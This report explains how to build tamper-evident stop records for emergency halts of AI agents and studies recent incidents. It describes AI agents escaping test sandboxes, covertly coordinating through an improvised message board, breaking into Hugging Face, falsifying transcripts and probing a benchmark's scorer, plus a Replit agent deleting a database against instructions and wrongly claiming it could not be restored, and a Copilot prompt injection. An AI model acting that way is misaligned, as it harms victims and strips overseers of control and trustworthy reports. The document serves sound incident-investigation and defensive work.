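# Append-only stop records for AI agents: what evidence to keep and how to protect sensitive data

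## What a stop record is and what it has to answer

A stop record is a set of linked entries that documents the emergency halt of an AI agent. It covers who or what ordered the halt, what condition the agent was in, and what people later learned about its effects in other systems. The record is append-only, which means that entries can be added but not changed or removed. Its readers are mostly people who were not present for the halt, such as the managers of the firm that ran the agent, an auditor, or sometimes a regulator or a court. There appears to be no settled standard for such a record, and "stop record" is a working term.

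### Agents, runs and tool calls

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their direct access to those tools (code, file systems, browsers, outside services), which lets them take actions that a chatbot would only describe. A tool call is a request by the agent to another program or service, such as a database query, a payment or an e-mail. A run is one continuous execution of the agent on a task until it finishes or halts.

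Most current agents are built around a language model, which only produces text. Ordinary software around the model turns that text into action. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, call this software scaffolding; others call it a harness. The scaffolding assembles the model's instructions and data, reads its output, passes any tool call to the right service and adds the reply to the model's next input. A run repeats this cycle, perhaps hundreds of times. Some agents also start other agents to handle part of the work.

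Because of this division of labour, the model has no direct access to a bank's ledger and receives only what the scaffolding passes back, which can be incomplete. Ezell and colleagues describe a programming agent that fails to correct a bug because it does not receive all the error messages. A record built only from the model's text would therefore show what the agent requested and received, which may differ from what happened. The recorder, the component that writes the stop record, has to take its entries from the scaffolding and the tools, and it has to be outside the agent's control.

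### Emergency stops and who orders them

An emergency stop is an unplanned halt of a running agent. A person, a fixed rule or a monitoring program can trigger it. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular says a monitor could watch for signs such as sudden spikes in call rates, unusually large data pulls and repeated permission denials. The same article also raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's own head of IT has the authority to stop an agent that came inside purchased software. Many firms will not have settled this in advance.

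The order to stop can also come from outside the company running the agent. Perez examined 1,213 reported cases of harm from AI systems, which two language models from rival laboratories had classified under his supervision, and found a stop in only 241. Companies' own decisions accounted for 76 of these, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, platforms and cloud providers for 34, and cutoffs built into the system for 32. These figures are weak evidence of how often a rule halts a business agent, because only about a tenth of the cases involved agentic systems (a category that here includes self-driving cars and robots) and a stop that quietly prevents harm rarely reaches a public database. They do suggest that the "ordered by" field should be able to hold a court order as well as the name of a rule. Whoever halts an agent may also hold none of its records. When the AI company Hugging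 Face shut out an intrusion in July 2026, it did not know that the intruders were agents under test at OpenAI.

An agent may not stop all at once. Perez lists six places where a halt can act: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. A halt at one of them can leave activity going at another. If the model stops producing text, instructions it has already issued may still execute. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs an investigator would want.

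Even within one program, a stop races against running tools, automatic retries, open requests for human approval and helper agents, according to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026). Scaffolding that checks for a stop once per step adds little overhead, but a tool call can start between checks. Checking before every tool start and every new model request closes that gap but requires more checks.

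### An invented example

Suppose an online shop runs a refund agent that may pay up to €200 per refund. A separate rule halts the agent when its refunds within ten minutes total more than €2,000. One afternoon, the twelfth refund, of €180, brings the total to €2,160.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:07:30 | The rule orders the stop |
| 14:07:31 | The main agent halts |
| 14:07:33 | A second agent, which the main agent had started, sends an e-mail |
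| 14:07:34 | The second agent halts |

Of 40 tool calls, 37 had finished and three had not. The agent had sent refund 13 but had received no reply. Refund 14 had timed out before the scaffolding received a result. Refund 15 was still in the queue.

### How it differs from logs, traces and incident reports

The shop probably has other records of that afternoon. Its activity log continuously records the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls during normal operation, and the stop record will refer to it often. But the log may describe the stop badly, or even wrongly. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, when a stop closes an open approval request, the model receives the message "denied, do not retry". Someone who later read only the model's inputs would reasonably conclude that a person had considered the request and refused it.

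Developers also keep debugging traces, which hold detailed timings, intermediate values and error messages. They turn tracing on and off, record only a sample of events, and overwrite old traces as their work requires. A trace can be the most informative document available after a stop, but it is unwise to rely on having one.

An incident report is an account written after the event, usually for readers outside the team. Ezell and colleagues adopt the OECD definition of an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An emergency stop may involve no such harm. For example, the shop may have recalled a faulty kettle and owed all twelve customers a refund. The stop would still be worth recording,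 if only because the shop can't know whether the refunds were owed until it has checked.

Public incident databases mostly lack sensitive material such as an agent's browser history or its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Ezell and colleagues therefore make separate recommendations about what an incident report should include and what developers and deployers should retain and make available to investigators on request. A stop record belongs with the retained material, and an incident report can draw on it without reproducing it.

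### The seven questions

An investigator should be able to answer seven questions from the stop record and the material to which it points.

1. **Who or what ordered the stop, and why?** For the shop this means the rule, the version in force, its threshold of €2,000 and the measured total of €2,160. Where a person gives the order, the record needs that person's identity and right to give it. Perez argues that a stop command must be authenticated, because an outsider can commandeer a system that obeys anyone who asks plausibly.

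2. **Which agent, version and configuration was running?** The name of the model is too little. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, the standing instructions that a developer supplies, led it to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations, as Ezell and colleagues recount. The entry has to identify the instructions, the scaffolding and the available tools as well.

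3. **What was the agent doing, and what information had it received?** A list of refunds looks the same whether the cause was a product recall or a prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Security testers have used an injected e-mail to extract sensitive user information through Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent. Only the inputs can tell the shop whether one of its customers did something similar.

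4. **Which actions did it take?** The answer covers all 40 tool calls with their order and status, including the three without a confirmed result. It also covers whatever the second agent did.

5. **Under whose authority?** Authority here means the permissions that the agent held at the time and the chain of people or agents that granted them. Every completed refund could have been within the €200 limit, with the problem only in the sum. The e-mail is harder to place: someone has to establish who allowed the main agent to start a second one, and whether permission to write to customers passed along with the task.

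6. **What effects remain in other systems?** No halt recalls a payment or an e-mail. Refunds 13, 14 and 15 could each add up to €200, so the total paid lies somewhere between €2,160 and €2,760, assuming that none of the refunds goes through twice. The answer sits with the payment provider and may arrive days later, which is one reason why the record must stay open to new entries after the agent has halted.

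7. **Did the stop work?** *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* offers conditions that a tester can check: once the system has accepted a stop, no tool starts and no new request goes to the model, open approval requests lapse, and helper agents halt too and report who stopped them. Judged by the main agent alone, the shop's stop took one second. The e-mail went out three seconds after the order, and whether it broke the conditions depends on when the stop had reached the second agent. A single time of halt cannot settle that. The record needs the time of the order, and then the times of acceptance and halt for each agent.

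The seventh question can be hard to answer in practice. In the engine that *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* examined, a crash on exit after a correct stop skipped the session-end hooks, small programs that should run when a session closes. If a recorder relied on such a hook to write its final entry, a successful stop could leave no evidence that it had worked.

### Terms for storing and protecting the record

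Append-only storage accepts new entries but lets nobody alter old ones, so a correction is added as a new entry that refers to the mistaken one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if even one character of the data changes. If each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, people can detect later alterations. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from data. Others can use the matching public key to check that an entry was signed with that secret key and hasn't changed since. Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the right key.

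Hashes and signatures protect integrity, meaning that recorded entries have not changed since the recorder wrote them. They do not ensure completeness. If the recorder was never notified of the second agent's e-mail, every hash in the shop's record would be valid even though the e-mail was missing.

Personal data is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The shop's record could easily contain a lot of it, such as customers' names, complaints and bank details, and the name of the employee who set the refund limit. Data minimisation is the principle of collecting and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose requires. It conflicts with the investigator's interest in keeping everything, since nobody knows on the day of the stop which details will matter.

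### How far existing rules go

Apart from duties to keep ordinary logs, the law specifies almost nothing about what must be preserved when an AI agent is stopped. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and none fully specifies what must be preserved. The closest he found is a 2026 Chinese rule for human-like interactive services, which requires a provider that limits or stops a service because of a major security threat to store the relevant records.

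The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that is not yet law, would require more. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt after a serious incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its telemetry, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would have to verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review. A report on the incident would be due within 15 days of the company learning of it. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, says forensic records would be preserved "so we actually learn from failures".

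Of the seven questions, the bill covers fairly well whether the stop worked and partly covers which system was running. How much it would preserve of the agent's inputs and actions depends on the meaning of "telemetry", which the text does not define. It does not require a list of the agent's permissions or of the effects left in other systems. Its duties would also apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology, so the shop would have to decide what to keep. According to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (Broadband Breakfast, 26 November 2026), Lieu wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before its lame-duck session ends.

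## What recent investigations could and could not reconstruct

A company that has to decide for itself what to keep can look at what past investigators needed and sometimes lacked. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small team of outside researchers each published an account based on partly different records.

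### What the victim's records showed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Agents found that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, the internal service they installed software packages from, and some used flaws in the same service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

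Hugging Face detected the intrusion when software that uses a language model to sort its security alerts connected several signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. By then the company had closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but it still did not know which language model had powered the attack.

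Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), eleven days later. The usual figure for its reconstruction is about 17,600 actions; the accompanying replay page, also called *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, counts 17,613. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had taken over a sandbox that another company's customer had left open to the public, and they used it as a base. While shutting them out, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox, then matched the commands in them with its own platform logs. The count is therefore a minimum, and much of it depends on evidence from a machine that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI.

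Hugging Face's own logs were better for showing what had not happened. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, reports that the agents read an internal database but never wrote to it, and that network flow logs, which record how much data moved between which machines, ruled out bulk extraction. The published software packages still matched their expected hashes. A list of the agents' commands could not have established any of this, because a command can fail or do more than its text suggests.

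The agents had also scrambled much of their traffic, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, as noze recounts. The investigators found the rest after working out the key. They had wanted to use a commercial language model for this, but commercial models refused to process the attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own hardware. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

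Hugging Face, the victim, gave an incomplete or doubtful account of how many agents were involved and what their aim was. It wrote of "the agent" and believed the aim was to steal the benchmark's solutions. The outside researchers, who could read the agents' written reasoning, counted about 700 of them and concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Platform logs are a poor guide to purpose, but reasoning traces offer some evidence of it, though they have their own difficulties.

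Readers can check the accounts against each other on timing. The table lists the daily counts that noze takes from Hugging Face's timeline alongside events that the outside researchers dated from OpenAI's material.

| Date (UTC) | Actions Hugging Face recovered | Events in OpenAI's material |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Agents take over the outside sandbox |
| July 10 | 1,135 | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials and shares them, about 09:40 |
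| July 11 | 7,677 | Agents read files on a Hugging Face server, about 04:40, and run code there, about 16:00 |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Many runs end at the same moment, about 01:30 |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Traffic between the agents drops sharply |

Both sets of records put the peak on July 11. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes Hugging Face's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The first file reading in the right-hand column and the last action that Hugging Face recovered, at 14:14 on July 13, are 57 and a half hours (2.4 days) apart. The victim's and operator's accounts therefore agree fairly well, even though their clocks and logs were independent.

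### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI had relevant evidence before the attack began. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing other machines in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the volume of agent traffic brought Artifactory down. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on July 7.

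Responders noticed the message board on June 27, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance at the time. This suggests that stop records should also include decisions not to stop. If the June 27 advice had included the reasons and evidence behind it, the people who investigated the outage a week later would have had a better starting point.

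The two companies then spent several days looking at the same event without knowing it. On July 17, a day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On July 19, a new alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigators had come across the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The companies connected the cases by comparing these details.

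OpenAI's stop took several steps over nine days. On July 20 responders shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories, removed 22 administrator accounts and blocked ExploitGym from running. By July 23 staff reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On July 29 it identified one more version from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut it down.

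Anyone who closed the stop record on July 23 would have wrongly certified that the halt was complete. A correcting entry added on July 29 would let a reader see what the responders believed on each date.

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, whose agents caused the damage. OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Hugging Face's records support only the parts about its own systems, not the account of what happened inside OpenAI's network, where agents also obtained administrator control of a cluster on July 19.

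### Six days with the transcripts

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the only independent account that draws on OpenAI's internal material, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

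The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and reasoning of a single run. They pieced together the copy's roughly 1.2 million entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. By tracing messages to the runs that wrote and read them, they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board. They attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

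The choice of transcripts shaped what the investigators could find. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way shows the attack but omits much of what led to it. After the investigators pointed out the gap, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any run that had touched the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, it would have relied on the first selection alone.

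The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of a run but none for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions within the available time and computing budget. The investigators developed their own method of estimating them and tested it against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. The method seems to have been accurate enough for a timeline measured in hours. It would be much weaker evidence of whether, for example, one agent used a credential before or after another had shared it. A recorder that timestamps each event as it happens avoids this problem.

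Wijk and colleagues estimated how much was missing from the transcripts with a test that other investigators could copy. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit more than 90% of it. Some transcripts broke off early, and others lost pieces when a container was reset. With a sample of 100, the true share could easily be several points higher or lower.

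This test works only because the messages and the transcripts were separate records. It also can't detect traffic that bypassed the board. The investigators found some of this traffic, with agents passing files through outside services and datasets on Hugging Face. They think it was a small minority of the communication.

Agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The investigators found no case in which an agent had succeeded in altering a transcript afterwards, though they could not rule it out. They also could not rule out tampering with the message board. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, but agents had administrator rights on the cluster that ran it by July 19, so they could have deleted or edited messages before then. The investigators consider this unlikely, but they could have ruled it out if the messages had been recorded somewhere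 the agents could not reach.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in full in six days. The three gave most of the work to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues call the agents "often-unreliable" but say they still had to defer to them substantially.

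Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis made this worse because the model had taken part in the incident. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

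Hugging Face also used a model to read its logs and judged the results much more favourably, saying the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. But the tasks were different. A person can check extracted commands and matched credentials against a log, while summaries of an agent's motives are much harder to verify. Records with fixed fields for time, status and actor would turn more of the analysis into work that a person can check.

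### The runs that ended on July 12

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time. All eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues could not say why the agents stopped.

The investigators could narrow down slightly why the runs stopped. The runs belonged to two batches that had started at different times, so a common time limit is a poor explanation. The agents had also not discussed a point when many of them would run out of budget. The investigators therefore think an unexpected outside process killed the runs. OpenAI dates its detection of suspicious activity to July 19, which makes a deliberate response to the attack improbable. A scheduled shutdown, an infrastructure fault or an engineer's unrelated decision would each fit what is known.

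If an engineer ended the runs because they looked odd, someone at OpenAI had a reason for concern a week before the company understood what was going on, whereas if a machine failed, the attack lost its coordinators by luck. The transcripts break off in the same way in either case, because a transcript doesn't show why something outside the run ended it. Whatever ended the runs, or the system that manages them, would have had to record the reason.

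The event of July 12 did not end the attack, whatever its cause. The last action that Hugging Face recovered came almost 37 hours later, after its security team had cut the agents' network access. Judged as a halt, the event would fail the last of the seven questions, based on evidence from Hugging Face, the victim of the attack.

### Were the outside investigators too restricted?

OpenAI set the limits of the METR and Redwood inquiry, which is an obvious criticism of it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only July 7 to 13. The researchers give the window as June 26 to July 13, but the wider window made little practical difference because virtually all the transcripts they reviewed were from July 7 or later.

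The investigators saw one transcript and no messages from the earlier period. OpenAI told them that replacing the compromised Artifactory service on July 6 erased the message board. OpenAI also says it had preserved the old service's storage the day before. The messages may survive there, but the investigators had to accept OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

The agreed questions were also narrow, covering the models involved, the instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the benchmark. They left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended and how well the company had investigated. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not question the research model, which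 the company had deactivated and encrypted.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The researchers state that the published text omits nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

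The investigators had better access than a summary of the restrictions suggests. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they questioned nine of its researchers. They took no payment but accepted computing credits. OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data, which substantially changed the report.

The criticism therefore does little to weaken the findings on what the agents did between July 7 and 13, where the researchers could test their data for gaps and publish the results. It is much stronger on the questions that matter most for a stop record. No outside party with comparable access has reported whether the July 20 containment worked or what the agents did at OpenAI between July 13 and 19. An access agreement made before any incident could include the halt in the investigation's scope and give investigators the right to choose the sample.

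### Three other cases

The companies needed a week after the last recovered action to connect their records. An agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, on June 18, 2026, but notification did not follow until September 10, 84 days later. If the portal's operator had kept detailed logs for 60 days, they would have been gone before anyone there had a reason to look. The agent's operator might still have a transcript, but the affected agency would then depend on that operator's record to learn what happened in its own system.

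The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had trouble with agents in its own test runs in July 2026. The incident was contained after unusual network traffic was discovered. Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's incident report when they mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Network records are useful because they don't depend on the agent's account of itself. They show that a machine contacted an address, when, and how much data passed. They usually reveal little about the purpose of the contact, and may not reveal the content if the connection is encrypted.

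The oldest case is also the closest to ordinary business use. In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming company. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's production database. Lemkin posted screenshots of the conversation on X, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion.

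The agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. The restored database showed that the conversation, the record most easily available to him, was wrong about the effect he cared about most. The agent also explained its actions, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the actual cause. Screenshots can prove what the agent wrote to Lemkin, but Replit's logs are needed to establish which commands reached the database and which permissions allowed them.

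Although the incidents differed in scale, the affected system repeatedly provided the evidence of what had changed. Hugging Face's database logs and Replit's restore function both provided information that a transcript could not. A stop record needs to reference such outside evidence and name whoever holds it, because the company that ran the agent often will not own it.

Network records set bounds on the estimated loss at Hugging Face and prompted containment at the AI Security Institute, in both cases without relying on the agents' transcripts. The institute's runs also have a stated reason for the intervention. For the OpenAI runs that ended on July 12, investigators had over a thousand transcripts but no stated reason, so they could not tell whether the runs ended because a safeguard had partly worked or by accident.

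## Recording the stop and the state of the agent

One short entry, written before the OpenAI runs ended on July 12, could have recorded why they ended. This kind of evidence is easiest to collect in the first minutes of a stop, and some of it cannot be collected later.

### The stop order

The recorder should write down the order to stop before anything carries it out. Many databases similarly log an intended change before making it, so that engineers can see after a crash what was under way. If a halt goes wrong, the record will contain the order but no matching report of success, so an investigator will know where to look. If the recorder writes the order down only afterwards, a crash during the halt can leave no evidence that anyone gave it.

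However, writing the entry first must not delay the stop. Otherwise anyone who could block the recorder, including the agent, could also block the stop. One workable rule is to give the recorder a fraction of a second to confirm the entry, then halt the agent whether or not it has done so, and mark any later entry as late. The wait should usually be short. The prototype in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) took a median of about 48 microseconds to write an event, and about 30 milliseconds or more for the slowest 1%. These times are from a single computer, so a recorder elsewhere on the network would take longer.

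For the refund agent, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Ordered by | Refund-total rule, version 7 |
| Reason | €2,160 refunded within ten minutes; limit €2,000 |
| Scope | The refund run and every agent it started |
| Method | Stop signal to the main agent's scaffolding, which passes it to helper agents |
| Time ordered | 14:07:30 |

The reason should include both the limit and the measured total, because someone may change the limit later. A person who orders a stop should be free to give a reason as brief as "refunds look wrong", because asking for a diagnosis would delay the stop.

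The scope of a stop order can be one run, one agent or all agents, and it affects how people later judge the stop. If the shop's order covered only the main agent, the stop worked as intended even though the second agent sent an e-mail three seconds later. If the order covered every agent in the run, that e-mail is evidence that the stop did not work as intended. When responders widen a stop, as OpenAI did several times in July, each extension needs its own order with its own times.

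### Three separate times

The entry for a stop needs at least three timestamps: when someone or something ordered the stop, when it took effect, and when the last observed action happened. A stop takes effect when the agents in its scope can no longer start an action. The last observed action is the latest one for which any system has evidence, and the entry should name that system.

In the shop's case, the stop order came at 14:07:30 and had taken full effect by 14:07:34, when the second agent halted. The last observed action was the e-mail at 14:07:33.

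The last observed action can change as evidence arrives. Suppose the mail provider's log later puts the same e-mail at 14:07:37, three seconds after the second agent halted. Either the stop failed or the two clocks disagree by four seconds. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) advises investigators to note how far each system's clock differs from UTC and whether each timestamp is in UTC or local time. The shop could settle the question in a minute with that note, but might never settle it otherwise, because someone may have corrected the clock in the meantime.

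Agents make the problem harder because their parts often run on several machines at once. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an agent security incident should contain, lists delays and inconsistent clocks among the technical difficulties. A counter helps within a single recorder, but it can't put the mail provider's events in order. The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues numbers every event in sequence and can mark events that ran concurrently, so that a reader doesn't mistake order of arrival for cause and effect.

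### Pausing or killing the agent

An operating system can pause a process, which stops execution but keeps the process's memory. It can also kill the process, which frees the memory and, if the process ran in a container, may delete its temporary files. The memory can hold queued tool calls, a partly received reply, and text that the scaffolding had not yet saved. Pausing the scaffolding doesn't pause a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers.

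Pausing leaves some risk because the process still holds its passwords and access keys, and if someone resumes it by mistake, it continues from where it stopped with outdated information. Helper agents may need a separate pause. Killing the process limits the harm sooner because nobody has to guard it while someone copies the memory. But many companies run software that automatically restarts failed programs, so responders have to switch that off or a new copy of the agent may start.

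Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting a system down before evidence collection is complete. They were writing for administrators responding to break-ins, and their advice doesn't directly apply to an agent that is still spending money. The shop's agent had refunded €2,160 within ten minutes. If a responder let it run for another five minutes while copying files, the shop could lose about €1,000 more.

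Nobody appears to have published a comparison of pausing and killing AI agents, so any rule is a matter of judgement. A sensible default is to block the agent's tools from outside, pause the agent and its helpers, copy the memory and then kill the processes. These steps need to follow each other closely, because the agent could react to being blocked. Brezinski and Killalea warn that disconnecting a machine from the network can trigger programs that wipe evidence. For an agent, each refused tool call returns an error message that becomes new input, and it might respond by trying another route or overwriting its own notes.

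If responders can't block the agent's tools, and its further actions could do serious or irreversible harm, they should kill it at once and accept the loss of any state not yet copied. They should do the same if the agent has administrator rights on its own machine, since it could interfere with the copying. The recorder should add an entry on what the kill destroyed, such as "memory not copied, queue lost", so that an investigator can tell an accepted loss from a deletion that someone wanted to hide. The loss will be small if the recorder has been saving each model input as the scaffolding sends it.

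### What to copy first

Digital forensics collects evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. Brezinski and Killalea begin with the processor's registers and cache, followed by memory and the list of running processes, temporary files, the disk, remote logs, the physical configuration and archived media. For an agent, a similar order would be:

1. process memory, including queued calls and partial replies
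2. the current context and temporary files
3. long-term memory and working files, which other agents may still be changing
4. logs that the model provider, the tool operators and the network team hold
5. code, settings and tool descriptions, if a version-control system already keeps old copies

Remote logs come late in this order because they usually outlast a computer's memory, but they may not exist. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue says that firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to be lost first. Three days after a request, clients have told her team that they could not find certain logs or had never stored them. Wityak's cases involve staff using AI tools without approval, and she gives no figures. Still, her experience suggests that one person should ask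 the holders of outside logs to suspend deletion while another copies the memory.

The copying tools should run from outside the agent's environment. Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators not to trust programs on the affected system, and this matters even more when the agent can write and run code there. They also recommend automating the procedure where possible and testing it beforehand. The shop nearly has to automate the copying, because its rule can trigger a stop at night when nobody is there to start it.

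### The state to save

Ezell and colleagues trace agent incidents to three kinds of cause. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between uses, such as its training, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors include the agent's task, its tools and the information it encounters. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. The researchers use "cognitive errors" to classify observed behaviour and don't assume a human-like mind.

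Three things could explain the shop's refunds. A new system prompt might have dropped the instruction to check for a returned item, a customer might have hidden an instruction in a complaint, or the agent might have applied one kettle's recall notice to another. The snapshot, a copy of the agent's state at the stop, has to contain enough information for the shop to distinguish between these explanations.

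| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model and scaffolding versions, with recent changes | The fault may have arrived with an update |
| Settings, such as temperature and random seed | A re-run needs them |
| Full system prompt | It may contain a harmful or missing instruction |
| Current context | It is the material the model was working from |
| Long-term memory | A false or planted note may date from an earlier run |
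| Pending plan and queue | They indicate what the agent would probably have done next |
| Available tools, with versions and descriptions | They set the limits of what the agent could do |
| Active limits, filters and monitors | A safeguard may have failed or been off |

The last row is easy to forget because safeguards are often outside the agent. METR's questions for an outside investigation include which safeguards were active at the time, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

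A version number often gives investigators too little information. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Investigators would need the list of changes to test that explanation, and only OpenAI has it.

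The context is the text available to the model when it produces its next output. Pustozerova and colleagues consider it even more important than the agent's own outputs, and they want tamper-proof storage for it because manipulated text may be gone after the incident. Scaffolding for long runs often summarises or removes older text to make room. The context at the moment of the halt might lack a complaint that the agent read at 13:30, so the shop needs the earlier contexts as well. The public accounts of the Copilot exploit lack this material, so readers can't tell whether the model failed to recognise the hidden commands or recognised them and complied anyway.

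For long-term memory, Pustozerova and colleagues accept a version number if the agent can't write to the memory and want a full copy if it can. They also distinguish the tools an agent could use from those it used. The snapshot covers the tools it could use, and it should include their descriptions as the model received them, since an attacker can hide instructions there.

The agent's plan may be a file, a to-do list, or only a few sentences in the context. If there is no plan, responders should not ask the agent to write one, because its answer would be new output and not evidence of its earlier state. The snapshot may contain customers' data and working passwords, so the shop has to encrypt it and replace the passwords.

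These lists rest on expert judgement. Neither group of researchers tested whether investigators reach better conclusions with a full snapshot than with a partial one. The evidence is stronger for saving context than for saving random seeds, because seeds are useful only if a re-run is possible.

### Why a re-run may turn out differently

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software around it usually picks one at random. The temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token, and the seed fixes the random choices. Even with both settings fixed, the output can vary. Servers may add numbers in a different order when they are busy, which can cause rounding differences that change the choice between two tokens with nearly equal chances.

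One different token can lead to a different tool call, which changes the rest of the run. If the refund agent had a 99% chance of repeating each of its 40 tool calls, independently of the others, it would have about a 67% chance of repeating all 40.

The agent's surroundings change too. The payment provider will now reply that it has already refunded the first customer. The model's provider may have replaced or withdrawn the model, and a customer such as the shop can't save a copy of it. Ezell and colleagues therefore want investigators of severe incidents to have access to the same model version and runtime environment. Even this may not be enough if several agents were involved. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that components that each work as expected can still cause an incident when they interact, so a re-run of one agent might look normal.

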